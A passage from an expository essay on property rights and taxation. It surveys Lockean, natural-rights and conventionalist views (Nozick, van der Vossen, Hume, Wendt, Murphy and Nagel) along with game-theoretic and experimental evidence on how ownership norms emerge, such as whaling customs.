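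Nozick's theory therefore depends on how things are first acquired. As G. A. Cohen observed in *Nozick on Appropriation*, buying and selling can only transfer titles that already exist. Van der Vossen (2009), who defends theories like Nozick's, agrees that the start of a chain of legitimate transfers has to be explained. Actual chains also include a good deal of conquest and theft, but the first acquisition would need explaining even if they did not.

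### Later defences

The philosopher Eric Mack relies less on labour than Locke did. In *The Natural Right of Property*, Mack (2010) argues that everyone has a right not to be prevented from making things her own, or from controlling them once she has. This right is original, meaning that she has it without doing anything to acquire it. Other people can respect it by following the rules of a justifiable practice of property. If the practice in her valley is to claim land by registering it, she can acquire a meadow without working it. Mack thinks this explains many cases of ownership that theories like Locke's cannot, because those theories require some feature of the act itself, such as labour, to make a thing hers.

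Mack's view is easier to believe than Locke's, but it offers the taxpayer less protection. If her right is that others follow the rules of a justifiable practice, a conventionalist will ask why a practice that includes an income tax could not be justifiable. Mack requires that no available alternative be significantly better at realising the features that make a practice justifiable. To argue for getting her £140 back, the worker would then have to compare whole systems of property, much as Murphy and Nagel propose.

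In *Persons, Rights, and the Moral Community* (1987), Loren Lomasky described human beings as pursuers of projects, which are lasting commitments that give a person reasons other people need not share. A woman who has spent ten years restoring a boat has a reason to care about it even if a stranger could get more use from it. Since everyone has projects, each person has reason to grant others some protected space in return for her own, and most projects require things as well as space.

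Van der Vossen argues similarly in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* that an artist's materials and a retired person's savings are part of what they are doing with their lives, so nobody can take or replace them without a real loss. This seems right about the boat, but it is harder to apply to part of a weekly wage that the worker never planned around. A tax she knows about in advance rarely interrupts a project, although a high enough one might stop her from starting it. The argument also gives people without property a reason to want some, and taxes may be how they get it.

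In *Governing Least* (2019), Dan Moller accepts a wider list of ways to acquire things and puts more weight on people creating value. Disputes about Locke tend to concern farmers and empty land, but a piano teacher earns her fee using almost no natural resources. She leaves no one with less land, so Locke's proviso hardly applies to her. However, her fee is hers only if the pupil owned the money, and his title to it depends, through banks and employers, on the rules that conventionalists emphasize.

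### How one person's act can bind everyone

If a settler fences a meadow and thereby owns it, millions of people she has never met acquire a duty to stay out. Van der Vossen traces the worry about this to Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist, who held that people are equal by nature, so one person's seizing a thing cannot end the others' freedom to use it unless they agree. Immanuel Kant thought that even an agreement between particular people would not be enough, and that fully rightful ownership requires a state that makes law on everyone's behalf. Jeremy Waldron and other recent philosophers argue similarly that a settler who binds everyone else by herself is acting as an unelected legislator.

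Van der Vossen replies that people change one another's duties all the time without claiming to be superior. Suppose Andy, who had shaved his head, lets his hair grow. Beth now has a duty not to touch his hair without permission. Andy did not ask her, but he hasn't claimed to be her superior either, because she already had a duty not to touch him. He only changed the facts to which that duty applied. Van der Vossen calls this altering a duty and distinguishes it from creating one, which he agrees no one may do to an equal.

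He then argues that acquiring property is like growing hair. There are two ways to describe what happens when Andy fences a field:

- If Andy fences a field, Beth comes to have a duty to stay out of it.
- Beth has always had a duty to stay out of any field that Andy fences.

Andy creates a duty on the first description but not on the second, because there Beth had a conditional duty all along and Andy only brings about the situation in which she has to act on it. Van der Vossen thinks the second description is correct, and that everyone has a corresponding natural right to own whatever they successfully acquire. Labour then only has to meet the condition, not create the duty.

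This seems too easy, because one could equally say that Beth has always had a duty to obey anyone who crowns himself king. Van der Vossen anticipates the objection and replies that everyone can be an owner at the same time, which is not true of being king. He also tries to show that the duty to respect owners is real, using the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that a person has a right when her interests are important enough to justify imposing a duty on others. He argues that people need things to live and to carry out their projects, and that they are far more prosperous in societies with secure property. They also need to be able to acquire things without waiting for others. The universal agreement Pufendorf described will never happen, and if ownership required a legitimate state, someone who burned a farmer's crops in a failed state would not be destroying her property.

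These interests also limit the right. It would be odd to justify property by everyone's need for it and then let the first owners shut everyone else out, so van der Vossen builds a proviso into the right itself, under which owners cannot insist on their property against people who have nothing at all. He does not say how much others must be able to acquire or whether third parties may act on their behalf, and he does not claim that the duties are absolute. He defends rights to possess, use and transfer things, but leaves aside the separate right to income, which matters most for claims about pre-tax pay. Someone could accept all of this and still support a tax that pays for housing for the homeless.

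In *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?*, Spafford (2020) argues against comparing the appropriation of land to growing hair. Beth cannot touch Andy's hair while he is bald, but that does not mean she is permitted to. Spafford says that touching it was forbidden all along and that growing it only made the forbidden act possible. But Beth was free to walk across the field before Andy fenced it, and now she is not. Andy's acquisition therefore imposes a new requirement on her even if it imposes no new general duty, and Spafford thinks that defenders of moral equality should object to the power to impose such requirements.

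One might reply that Andy's hair takes something from Beth too, because she could once wave her hand through the space it now fills. Spafford answers that waving a hand through empty air and brushing against someone's hair are different acts. The first is still permitted, although she can no longer do it there, and the second never was. A follower of van der Vossen could similarly argue that crossing an unowned field and crossing Andy's field are different acts. But Spafford distinguishes acts by their physical parts, and both crossings may involve exactly the same footsteps over the same grass, so he can reject this argument.

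Hair and land do differ in the way he says, but it is less clear that the difference makes acquisition objectionable. Van der Vossen mentions a driver who starts keeping to the right, and others copy her until it becomes the custom. She has helped to impose a requirement on later drivers that they would not otherwise have had, yet nobody would accuse her of ruling them. Her case is innocent, perhaps because the other drivers joined in.

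### Whether strangers could know who owns what

The draft *Mine Alone?* develops this last possibility. It is unsigned, but the philosopher Sean Aas is very probably its author, since one of its notes cites his work as "my alternative". He accepts van der Vossen's point that new duties need not be sinister, and objects only to people appointing themselves owners.

1. To acquire something unilaterally is to gain authority over others without anyone else intentionally taking part.
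2. Nobody can gain authority strong enough to block taxes in that way.
3. So nobody can unilaterally acquire property rights that block taxes.
4. So there are no natural property rights that block taxes.
5. So some libertarian arguments that taxation takes what people own must fail, though others might succeed.

Most of the argument concerns the second step, which relies on the difficulty strangers have in settling on one of several reasonable sets of rules. Even strangers who all want a just society face this difficulty. If one settler respects every fence and another respects only planted ground, they will clash over a fenced but unplanted meadow, and neither has made society more just. Each needs to know which rules the other will follow and what the other expects of her. Until they share a practice, a settler who gives up using the meadow may achieve nothing by it.

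A defender of natural rights can point to much simpler cases. If a woman has built a farm herself, a stranger needs no theory of coordination to see that he should not trample her crops. *Mine Alone?* grants this but denies that it makes her the owner. Her need for food might give her a right to live off the land, but an owner also decides whether strangers may camp in the far corner or graze a goat there. Her interest in having that authority competes with their interests in using the land and in not having to obey her. And a right to live off the land would rarely rule out a tax, because any remotely plausible tax system leaves people with more than they would have without a society.

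Libertarians like Nozick will answer that coordination is irrelevant because rights bind us whatever other people do. *Mine Alone?* replies that no one can be confident about what those rights are. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether acquisition requires labour, occupation or just a sign, and about what the proviso demands. When it is uncertain whether someone has a right, the consequences of respecting it seem to matter again, and if they do, so does the coordination problem. For example, it might be wrong to kill one person to save ten others if he is certainly innocent, but killing him may become permissible as the chance that he is an attacker and the number of lives at stake increase.

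This is the weakest part of the argument, and the draft expresses a lack of confidence in it. Uncertainty often gives us reason to be more careful about a possible right. A hunter who can't tell whether he is looking at a deer or a person should not shoot. A libertarian could say that strangers should likewise stay off land that somebody might own. But caution does not help when two settlers claim the same meadow, because giving way to one may wrong the other.

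Somebody might own the meadow even if nobody can know who, but *Mine Alone?* argues that authority is unlikely to be an unknowable fact of this kind. Raz held that the point of authority is to help people act on the reasons they have, which it cannot do if they don't know whom to obey. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that people who owe someone a duty must be answerable to her, so that she can reasonably resent it if they ignore her. If a man treads on a stranger's toe and she protests, he can say that he did not see it, and both will then agree about what happened. But if he crosses a field and a woman shouts that it is hers, then without any practice to consult he can only ask whether it is. He leaves confused, and it is hard to see what he has done to deserve her resentment.

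This need not threaten people's rights over their own bodies, since everyone can see where one body ends and another begins. But it is a problem for Locke's followers, who usually hold that governments need the consent of the people they rule. Spafford (2023) argues in *Property and Legitimacy* that if ownership is a form of authority, Locke's followers should require consent for ownership too.

Even without a law, villagers could know from custom who owns which meadow, and *Mine Alone?* concedes that a tax might then take what custom had made theirs. But the custom could block the tax only if it had more authority than a democratic state. Katz, in *Property's Sovereignty*, treats ownership as a form of authority and argues that liberal societies must preserve the position of owner, but that its benefits and burdens are not basic in the same way, so a government can tax an owner without undermining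 her ownership.

### Whether natural rights can judge conventions

Defenders of natural rights want a standard that can condemn bad laws. Bryan (2017), in *The Conventionalist Challenge to Natural Rights Theory*, examines the worry that they cannot have one, because social and legal conventions shape the rights meant to serve as that standard. In an example from Lomasky, a settler sees a territory of 6,400 acres from a mountaintop. He rides around 3,200 of them, marks the boundaries of 1,600, grazes cattle on 800, fences 400, clears 200 and plants 100. The next arrival cannot tell from any principle about labour or first possession how much of this the settler owns.

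Bryan answers that natural rights have a clear core, but that conventions have to settle the less clear cases. Anyone who pulls up the settler's crops wrongs him, and a law that let only nobles own land would be unjust in any country. In his dissertation, *Natural Rights and Convention*, he adds that people's natural rights require them to create such conventions. But if several conventions would respect the core equally well, a defender of natural rights also has to explain why the settler must obey the one his neighbours happen to have.

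An obvious explanation is that everyone benefits from following the same rules. The legal philosopher John Finnis, drawing on Aquinas, made a similar argument. Bryan objects that natural rights are supposed to limit what people may do for the common good, so it is awkward to use the common good to decide what those rights are. Kantians answer that only a state can impartially settle what the rights are, but then the rights no longer exist before the law.

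Christmas (2021), in *Answering the Conventionalist Challenge to Natural Rights Theory*, rejects both explanations and tries to stop the question from arising. He distinguishes rules that regulate an activity from rules that define it. A rule that people should queue for coffee regulates waiting, which people could do without the rule. The rules for making a promise define promising, so someone who tries to promise by eating a pizza has failed to promise rather than behaved badly. Christmas thinks natural rights are vague when philosophers state them in words that already carry a moral verdict, such as "acquire". If philosophers say instead that people come to own unowned things by using them in an ongoing activity, local conventions will still define what counts as farming or grazing, but they will not decide whether farmers should own their farms.

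He illustrates this with a case of nuisance. A man in nineteenth-century England fires bricks on his own land to build a house, and the smoke drifts over his neighbour's garden. The smoke does not violate the neighbour's property right, because people there ordinarily built houses this way and the neighbour would have to put up with the smoke just as others would put up with his. The same smoke might violate that right in a place where nobody fires bricks at home.

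Christmas's proposal narrows the dispute about the 6,400 acres, because grazing cattle is an ongoing use of land and riding around it is not. Grazing may not make the settler sole owner of the pasture, since somebody else could perhaps pick berries there without disturbing the cattle. Christmas would accept this, since he argues in *Ambidextrous Lockeanism* (2019) that Lockean principles often support various kinds of commons. He still has to explain why ongoing use should matter more than being first or putting up a fence, and the long disagreement among Locke's followers suggests that this will not be easy.

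Wages are also harder to fit into Christmas's account than pasture. People can see what it is to farm a field, but what counts as being paid £742 depends on the rules of banks, employers and the tax office. A conventionalist can say that being paid a wage in Britain ordinarily includes having tax deducted. Christmas could reply that payment is one activity and the deduction is a further rule imposed on it. He would then need to describe payment without the tax rules, and to justify preferring that description without assuming the pre-tax baseline.

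## The view that property is conventional but still binding

A rule can be conventional and still create moral duties. British drivers keep to the left only because other British drivers do. Parliament could change the rule, as Sweden changed its own in 1967, but anyone who drives on the right tomorrow will do something seriously wrong. The third position on property holds that ownership works in a similar way, so anyone who takes the worker's £602 while the present rules are in place wrongs her. This would explain why it is wrong to steal a bicycle from a rich neighbour who never rides it, without assuming that the neighbour owned it before there were any laws.

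It is harder to explain how an owner could have a claim against the government. A driver who prefers the left has no complaint if Parliament moves everybody to the right with enough notice. If owners are in the same situation, they have claims against thieves but not against legislators, and the third position hardly differs from Murphy and Nagel's.

### Hume on stable possession

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic version of this position in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He began by arguing that nature has equipped people poorly to meet their needs. A lion needs a lot of meat but is strong enough to catch it, and a sheep is weak but can live on grass. Humans need food, clothes and shelter, and are bad at getting any of them alone. They do much better in groups because they can combine their strength and divide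 up the work.

But people in groups quarrel over possessions, because a thief can carry off a sack of grain and eat it, whereas he can't take and enjoy another person's peace of mind or get the use of a body he injures. There are also never enough possessions to go round, and people are generous mainly to their family and friends. Hume thought most people cared more about others, taken together, than about themselves, but a father who steals grain to feed his children leaves his neighbour as hungry as a selfish thief would.

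Hume's solution was a rule that everyone leaves everyone else in possession of what they have. People do not need to promise to follow it. Two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke because each sees that it suits him to do so if the other does the same. Hume thought the rule about possessions developed in the same way, slowly and after many damaging quarrels. He thought people have no idea of property until they follow such a rule, so it is a mistake to explain justice as respect for property.

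Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of a later book, that property rules would be unnecessary without scarcity. If nature gave everyone everything they could want, he thought, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. He also thought that in a famine the authorities may open private granaries without the owners' consent. He held that "public utility is the sole origin of justice", so in his view owners have real claims, but those claims are no stronger than their purpose requires.

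A rule of stable possession still leaves open who should possess what. Hume thought people would start by letting everyone keep what they already had, and would then add rules about first occupation, long possession and inheritance. He doubted that usefulness alone could settle the details. In one of his examples, two groups of Greek colonists each send a messenger to claim a deserted city. The messengers race, and the slower one throws his spear into the gate before the other arrives. Hume could not say which group owned the city. Like the case of the settler's 6,400 acres, this one seems to have no answer until people adopt a rule for it.

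### Why people follow an arbitrary rule

Biologists have a simple model, called the hawk-dove game, of how such a rule can last. Two animals meet over something worth 4 to either of them. A hawk always fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, the winner gains 4 and the loser loses 10. Each has an even chance of winning, so they average −3. Two doves get 2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets all 4.

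Doves do well together, but a single hawk among them would do twice as well, so hawks multiply. Their share stops growing at 40 per cent of the population, because hawks and doves then both get an average payoff of 1.2.

Now suppose that the two animals never arrive together, and that each arrives first half the time. The animals could follow the rule that the possessor fights and the intruder gives way. No animal then has to fight, and each averages 2. The reverse rule would work equally well. The table gives the average payoff to a single animal in a population where all the others follow one of these rules.

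| The single animal's behaviour | Others let the possessor keep it | Others let the intruder take it |
|---|---|---|
| Always fights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never fights | 1 | 1 |
| Fights only as possessor | 2 | −0.5 |
| Fights only as intruder | −0.5 | 2 |

An individual animal does best to follow whichever rule the others follow. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare conclude that we should expect animals to care about who arrived first, even if it doesn't affect the value of the thing or who would win a fight. But they also include the reverse rule as an equilibrium, and leave students to work out why we never observe it.

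Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, take the rarity of the reverse rule as a sign that the model omits something important about real animals. For example, the model assumes that animals always know which of them is the owner. Another explanation is that under the reverse rule a territory would change hands every time an intruder turned up, so no animal would hold it long enough to raise young. Similarly, a farmer would not plant a field she had to give up to the next passer-by.

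People also seem drawn to the familiar rule that the possessor keeps the thing. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which possession led participants to coordinate on this rule, and never on its reverse. They coordinated best when the possessor had earned the thing. A follower of Locke might welcome this last result, but it could also mean that effort is a sign everyone can easily notice.

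The payoffs in the table depend on each animal being the possessor half the time. Someone who is the possessor in only a tenth of her encounters averages 0.4 under the familiar rule, a third of what she could expect if nobody followed any rule. She would have to be the possessor in more than three-tenths of her encounters to do better with the rule than without it. But she still has to comply, because she loses 3 on average if she fights a possessor who fights back. She is like Hale's man with no money, who respects other people's property because the police will make him. Her compliance is therefore no evidence that the rule is fair to her.

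### From interest to obligation

We therefore need a further argument to show that a stable rule creates moral duties. Mattey points out in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that Hume asked first how people establish the rules and then, separately, why we think it morally ugly to break them. Anyone in a small group can see that a theft threatens the rule, but in a large society a single theft makes almost no difference, and the thief may be better off. Hume thought we condemn the thief anyway because we sympathise with the people theft harms.

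Hume also saw that single acts of justice can do harm. If a good man repays a fortune to a miser, the public might have been better off if he had kept it. Hume thought the man should still repay it, because the benefits come from everyone following the rule and would disappear if people made exceptions whenever they saw a better use for the money. The same argument applies to the rich neighbour's bicycle.

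To show that the rule binds everyone, Hume claimed that each person gains from it on balance. He was comparing a society that has property with the collapse of society, which would leave nearly everybody worse off. But a woman who is rarely the possessor could compare the current property rules with rules that would give her more. Murphy and Nagel can agree with Hume that some system of property is better than none, and say that the real disagreement is about which system to have.

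Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people think of property as conventional. In earlier studies, participants judged stealing to be wrong whatever the local rules were, but the researchers had told them who owned the stolen thing. *Ownership and Convention* describes several experiments about the rules of ownership themselves. Participants seemed to treat these rules as conventional, but they would not accept just any convention as a genuine rule of property. These findings make it harder to argue that natural property rights are simply common sense, though they do not prove that the participants are right. They also suggest that Murphy may have been too quick to think that the public sees property law as reflecting natural rights.

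### Compromise without agreement about justice

*Taxes, Property, Justice* leaves open what a just system of taxes would look like, but citizens have to set next year's taxes without first agreeing about justice. In *A Defense of Horizontal and Vertical Equity in Taxation*, the legal scholar Ira Lindsay argues that the standards of horizontal and vertical equity, which Murphy and Nagel reject, give people who disagree about deeper principles a focal point for compromise.

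A focal point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. For example, friends who lose each other in a railway station may all go to the clock. Suppose three citizens have to pay for a flood barrier. One thinks the rich earned their money, another thinks they hold it unjustly, and the third wants whichever tax does the least damage to the economy. None will persuade the others. A rule that people with the same income pay the same amount may be nobody's first choice, but each citizen can check whether the others are following it. Without some such rule, they would all lobby for exemptions.

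Lindsay's theory of property is Humean in the same way. People with opposed ideas of justice still need to live together, and the existing conventions about who owns what let them do so without settling their differences. This gives them a reason to attach some weight to pre-tax entitlements. They already accept in practice that the employer's £742 goes to this worker, and if they ignored that when setting taxes, they would reopen every argument about who should have what. Her gross pay can be an agreed starting point for bargaining even if she doesn't deserve it. This baseline is much weaker than the one Murphy and Nagel attack, because she cannot object simply to being taxed, though she can object if the government taxes her more than a colleague on the same pay and cannot explain why.

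Murphy and Nagel can reply that an employee's gross pay still depends on whom the government bills for National Insurance. But gross pay can be arbitrary and still be a useful focal point, as long as everyone uses it, just as people can agree to meet at the station clock even though the ticket office would do equally well. The reply is stronger if the law bills some firms and the employees of others, because gross pay is then no longer a common measure. Lindsay's article *Tax Fairness by Convention* (2016) defends horizontal equity, which is probably easier to use as a compromise than vertical equity, because people who accept vertical equity still have to agree on how steeply taxes should rise.

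The American philosopher Gerald Gaus also began with disagreement but expected more of the state. In *Coercion, ownership, and the redistributive state*, Gaus (2010) argued that a state respects people as free and equal only if it can justify its coercive laws to each of them. He thought that many liberal systems, including egalitarian ones, could pass this test, but that socialist systems could not. He also thought that the test on the whole favours classical liberalism, which means a smaller state and fewer redistributive taxes.

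A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a tax is justified only if every citizen would rather have it than have no government. Anna would accept a rate of up to 25 per cent, Ben up to 45 per cent and Carla up to 70 per cent. Carla's ideal rate is 60 per cent, but she would choose 20 per cent over no government. Only rates of 25 per cent or less are acceptable to all three, so the person who most dislikes taxes sets the limit.

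The result depends on whether citizens judge laws separately or as a package. Anna might reject a welfare programme on its own but accept it as part of a package that includes the law protecting her house. The political philosopher Fabian Wendt, in *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, mentions this as a difficulty for any test that compares laws with having no law, since there may be several reasonable ways to package them. Gaus proposed packaging only issues whose justifications depend on one another. Murphy and Nagel would say that property and tax are such issues, and if so, Anna cannot accept property law while vetoing the taxes that come with it.

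For Lindsay, a compromise can be worth keeping even if some of the people who keep it think it unjust, so he does not need a law that everyone has sufficient reason to endorse. He and Gaus might therefore disagree about a country where taxes have been high for generations. Gaus could call those taxes illegitimate if some citizens would reasonably prefer to have no such law. Lindsay's argument seems to favour leaving them roughly as they are, since they are part of a settlement people have learned to live with. The argument is weaker when applied to people whom the settlement treats badly. Bentham's Russian slaves, for example, had never struck a compromise with their landlords, and avoiding a new quarrel would have been a poor reason for them to respect the old rules.

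### Why useful rules create moral claims

Wendt (2023) agrees with Murphy and Nagel that taxation as such does not infringe anyone's moral entitlements. He argues that existing property conventions, including tax laws, at least partly determine what each person is morally entitled to. Nobody doubts that these conventions determine what people legally own, but Wendt needs to explain how they can have any moral authority.

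Wendt thinks property conventions are binding partly because we could not manage without them. Even if natural property rights exist, they do not determine how far down a landowner owns the oil under her field, how much smoke a factory may release, or how someone could come to own a share in an investment fund. Conventions settle these points. Wendt also thinks that secure private property makes people richer by making markets work, and that it lets them run their own lives. These benefits do not depend on anyone having acquired anything in a state of nature.

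A useful institution does not always bind the people it applies to. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagined an Institution for the Advancement of Philosophers. It might do excellent work, but philosophers who never joined would not owe it anything. A critic can ask why property conventions should bind people who never agreed to them.

Wendt first replies that almost nobody thinks it is generally fine to steal what others legally own, and that for his purposes he could simply assume this common view is right. This reply will not persuade Murphy and Nagel, because many people also think that their gross pay belongs to them. If we can trust popular opinion about theft, we need a reason not to trust it about tax.

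Wendt's second reply is better. He argues that people have a basic interest in being able to acquire things under a shared system of property, because they need secure possessions to carry out their projects. He thinks this interest is important enough to give everyone a natural right to acquire property by following the conventions around them. Those conventions determine what someone has to do to exercise the right. Mack defended a similar right. Wendt's version explains why property differs from Simmons's institution, since a thief interferes with someone's plans, while a philosopher who ignores the institution doesn't interfere with anyone's.

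He also thinks that useful conventions create legitimate expectations, so people's reliance on them has some moral weight. This argument supports a claim to take-home pay much more strongly than a claim to gross pay. The worker has planned her rent around £602, and if she has ever looked at a payslip, she did not expect to keep the other £140.

### Unjust rules that still bind

In Wendt's theory, even unjustifiable conventions usually determine what people are morally entitled to. He calls a convention useful if it does more good than harm. To be justifiable, it must also meet a moral standard, which depends partly on the alternatives. A useful convention can therefore be unjustifiable because a much better one is available.

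Suppose only eldest sons may inherit farms in some country. People there still plant and sell crops, and they are better off than they would be if nobody could be sure of keeping a harvest. But the legislators could easily let daughters inherit too, so the present law is unjustifiable and the legislators have a duty to change it. On Wendt's view, a man who steals an eldest son's tractor before the law changes still wrongs the son.

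Wendt accepts that some readers will find this scandalously conservative. He replies that most people think stealing is wrong even in societies with unjust property laws. He also limits the claim. Entitlements under unjustifiable rules are probably weaker, so a younger sister who occupied part of the farm in protest might be acting permissibly. The claim also doesn't imply that the eldest son should get compensation when the legislators finally change the law. Some conventions are so harmful that they create no entitlements at all. Wendt's example is slavery, since slaves own themselves whatever the law says.

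Wendt thinks moral entitlements are often indeterminate when there is no convention or when the convention is not useful. Nobody has made a rule about who owns the sweat that runners leave on the street, because nobody has needed one. A stranger on another continent clearly does not own it, but beyond that there may be no answer. A follower of Nozick would expect that every case could be settled, at least in principle, by tracing titles back to a just acquisition. Wendt replies that almost nothing people own today has a clean history of that kind. He thinks people should respect existing titles anyway if nobody has a better claim, because a system of property is supposed to give people reliable control over what they own.

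The younger sister could ask why she should be bound by rules that mainly benefit others. Wendt's standard of usefulness adds up benefits and harms across society, but the right he uses to explain her duty is supposed to protect each person's interest in acquiring property. If a law frustrates her interest, it is hard to see why she owes much to the brother who benefits. Wendt seems right that her duty is weaker, though she might reasonably think it is weaker than he allows.

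### The rocks and the statue

Wendt holds that owners have claims against thieves, and he agrees with Murphy and Nagel about tax. He disagrees with them in that he thinks the reasons for having property also limit what the rules of property may be.

Suppose a woman legally owns some rocks in her garden and builds a statue from them. Wendt thinks the statue would be hers even if no law mentioned statues, because owning the rocks should include being free to make something from them. Her entitlement is partly conventional, since she owned the rocks under rules that people made. It is also partly non-conventional, since those rules would fail in their purpose if owners had no control over their things. She would have a moral complaint if officials took the statue, whatever legal authority they claimed. The argument does not require her to have had a natural right to the rocks.

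Wendt generalises from the statue to all property. Any justifiable system must give owners some control over what they own and some right to exclude others from it and to transfer it. A tax that left them with too little of these would infringe an entitlement that legislators did not create. Wendt therefore holds that ordinary taxation is unlike confiscation, but that excessive taxation can wrong the taxpayer in a similar way to confiscation.

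He does not say how high a tax has to be before it is excessive. Suppose every justifiable tax system would take between £60 and £250 of the worker's £742. Her present tax of £140 then does not infringe her entitlement. If the government took £520, leaving her with £222, it would infringe her entitlement, but nobody could say exactly how much she should have kept. The justifiable systems would leave her with anything from £492 to £682, so the government should return at least £270 and perhaps as much as £460. The statue case has no such range, because she would have the statue if the officials had left it alone.

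To reconcile this with the claim that even unjustifiable rules determine who owns what, Wendt argues that once the government has collected the £520, the money no longer belongs to her, legally or morally. She has only a better claim to it, which means that the government ought to return it and make it hers again. This distinction explains why she could not simply take the money back from a pensioner who had received it as a benefit.

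### How much of this Murphy and Nagel can accept

Murphy and Nagel could accept nearly all of this. They would probably say that people need some secure property to run their own lives, and that their own view already counts this among the values for judging whole systems. But the need for secure property does not make £742, or any other pre-tax amount, morally important.

Wendt concedes most of this. He says that nobody has a partly non-conventional entitlement to her full pre-tax income if any justifiable tax system exists. He adds that the conventions entitle a worker only to her after-tax income and do not give her employer the power to pay her at any rate other than the current one. This last point rules out an argument Nozick's followers might make, that the employer owned the whole £742 and could hand it over untaxed.

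The remaining disagreement is about why an excessive tax is wrong. Murphy and Nagel would call it part of an unjust system. Wendt would add that it wrongs the taxpayer in particular, and he holds that even permissible infringements of property require compensation. If he is right, a government that has overtaxed her for a year should refund some of the money, whereas on Murphy and Nagel's view it might be enough to adopt a just system from now on. But they could also support a refund if they thought a just system would include one, so the practical difference may be small.

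The same reasoning also helps people who own very little. Wendt argues in other work that if property exists so that people can pursue their projects, a justifiable system must ensure that everyone has enough to pursue them. A worker with nothing left after rent and food can therefore object to the rules on the same grounds as an owner whose taxes are too high. If giving her enough requires taxing others more heavily, their current low taxes are part of why the system is unjustifiable.

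## Does dependence on the state cancel a claim to pre-tax income?

Murphy and Nagel's central argument is that because there is no market without government, we cannot judge a tax by comparing it with pre-tax income. Some critics deny that markets need government, because people have owned and traded things where no state enforced their rights. Others accept that they do but deny that anything follows about the worker's £742, since people have a right to many things that they depend on the state for.

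Murphy and Nagel take the premise from Hobbes, who thought that without a ruler people would live in a war of all against all. Maultzsch (2004), in *Morals and Markets*, quotes their claim that everyone's welfare in such a war would be very low and "roughly equal". Murphy and Nagel need the equality as well as the low welfare, because if a gifted person would have been richer than her neighbours even without a government, she could say she does not owe that part of her advantage to the state.

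### Who owned a whale

The law professor Robert Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, used the practices of whaling crews to test the idea that only the state can create property rights. Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries spent years at a time on remote seas. A single whale could be worth over $2,000 when an average American family lived on $600 to $800 a year. One crew often harpooned a whale and lost it, and another crew then caught it.

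British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile. They followed a rule called fast-fish, loose-fish, under which a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected the two. If the whale broke free, anyone could take it.

Sperm whales swim faster, dive deeper and fight harder, so a crew might have to cut the line to save the boat. They also swim in schools, so a crew could catch more by harpooning one, leaving it to drag a float, and going straight to the next. Where sperm whales were the main prey, American crews tended to accept that a whale belonged to whoever harpooned it first, as long as those hunters kept up the chase and made their claim before another crew began stripping the blubber.

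On Cape Cod, whalers shot finback whales from a distance with explosive lances, and the carcasses sank and washed ashore days later. The whaler owned the carcass but paid a small reward to whoever found it.

Ellickson found no evidence that any government or trade association had made these rules. Captains came from a few small ports and visited one another at sea to exchange news and letters, so a captain who cheated could expect people at home to hear about it. At least four of the five reported American cases about whales at sea concern catches made between 1852 and 1862, after more than a century of American whaling. When such disputes reached British or American courts, judges generally deferred to the whalers' customs.

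Deal (2011), however, argues in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* that an American court misunderstood whaling practice, and that legal scholars then took its ruling as proof that the whole North Pacific fleet followed one rule. He says whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, had no universal norms and settled each dispute by common sense. His account does not support Hobbes, because the crews still decided who should have the whale without going to war over it. But it makes the whalers a less certain example of ownership, because a crew that gives up half a whale to end an argument may not think the other crew owned it.

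Ellickson also conceded that the customs did nothing to stop whalers from hunting too many whales. He thought a formal body could have managed quotas better, and that rules that benefit one group may harm outsiders more than they help the group. So rules of ownership can arise without a state and still be unfair to people who had no part in making them. The whalers also depended partly on states, since they sold their oil in countries that had courts and police.

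### Ownership in the laboratory

Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, turned Ellickson's account into a computer game for 144 students in 24 groups of six. Each player steered a stick figure and tried to harpoon white circles, which were worth a dollar each in the first version. The researchers did not tell the students that the game was modelled on whaling or suggest any rule about who owned a circle. If two players caught the same circle, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents disappeared, so the group risked losing money whenever somebody harpooned a circle that another player was already pulling in. Players could talk in a chat room between rounds.

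Six groups hunted slow circles that were fairly easy to catch. Three of these groups agreed to leave a circle to whoever had hit it first, or as one student put it, "first tagged first served". They averaged 1.8 wasteful harpoons a round in the last six rounds, while the other three groups, which never settled on a rule, averaged 8.0. Another six groups hunted faster circles that were harder to catch, and none of them did as well as the three groups that had agreed on a rule. The researchers had expected the players hunting faster circles to adopt the American whalers' rule and pay extra for harpoons that marked a circle as theirs, but most bought the cheaper kind.

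The researchers then ran sessions with twelve students each, who played in pairs for thirteen rounds. The three pairs that had wasted least then formed one group, and the other three formed another. With slow circles, the well-behaved groups averaged 9.3 wasteful harpoons over six rounds, and the badly behaved groups averaged 29.3. When the researchers switched to faster circles without warning, waste began to rise in the well-behaved groups as a whole, and players in one of them ended the session reminiscing about "the good ol' days".

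Some of these students came to respect one another's catches without any police, but mainly when they were playing with other cooperative people. Wilson and colleagues suggest that whaling had a similar selection process, because people who ignored the customs would have failed at it or found other work. A country can't choose its population this way, which is one reason it might need courts when a whaling fleet does not.

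Players in the whaling game could share a catch but had no obvious way to steal a landed one. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) studied a small economy of producers and traders who could steal freely. In some groups, property emerged when members saw what they could gain from trade and persuaded one another to stop stealing. Giving participants ways to protect their goods privately worsened outcomes on average. In a related experiment, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, participants in five of six sessions invented a convention of "mutual taking", which allowed trade to crowd out theft.

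Trade with strangers is harder than trade within a small group. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson set up three villages that had to cooperate to import a good from abroad. Participants who had previously played without enforced property rights found it harder to build trading relationships. A modern salary depends on a long chain of dealings between strangers, so this result may be more relevant to the worker than the success of six people sharing a chat room.

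### What children think

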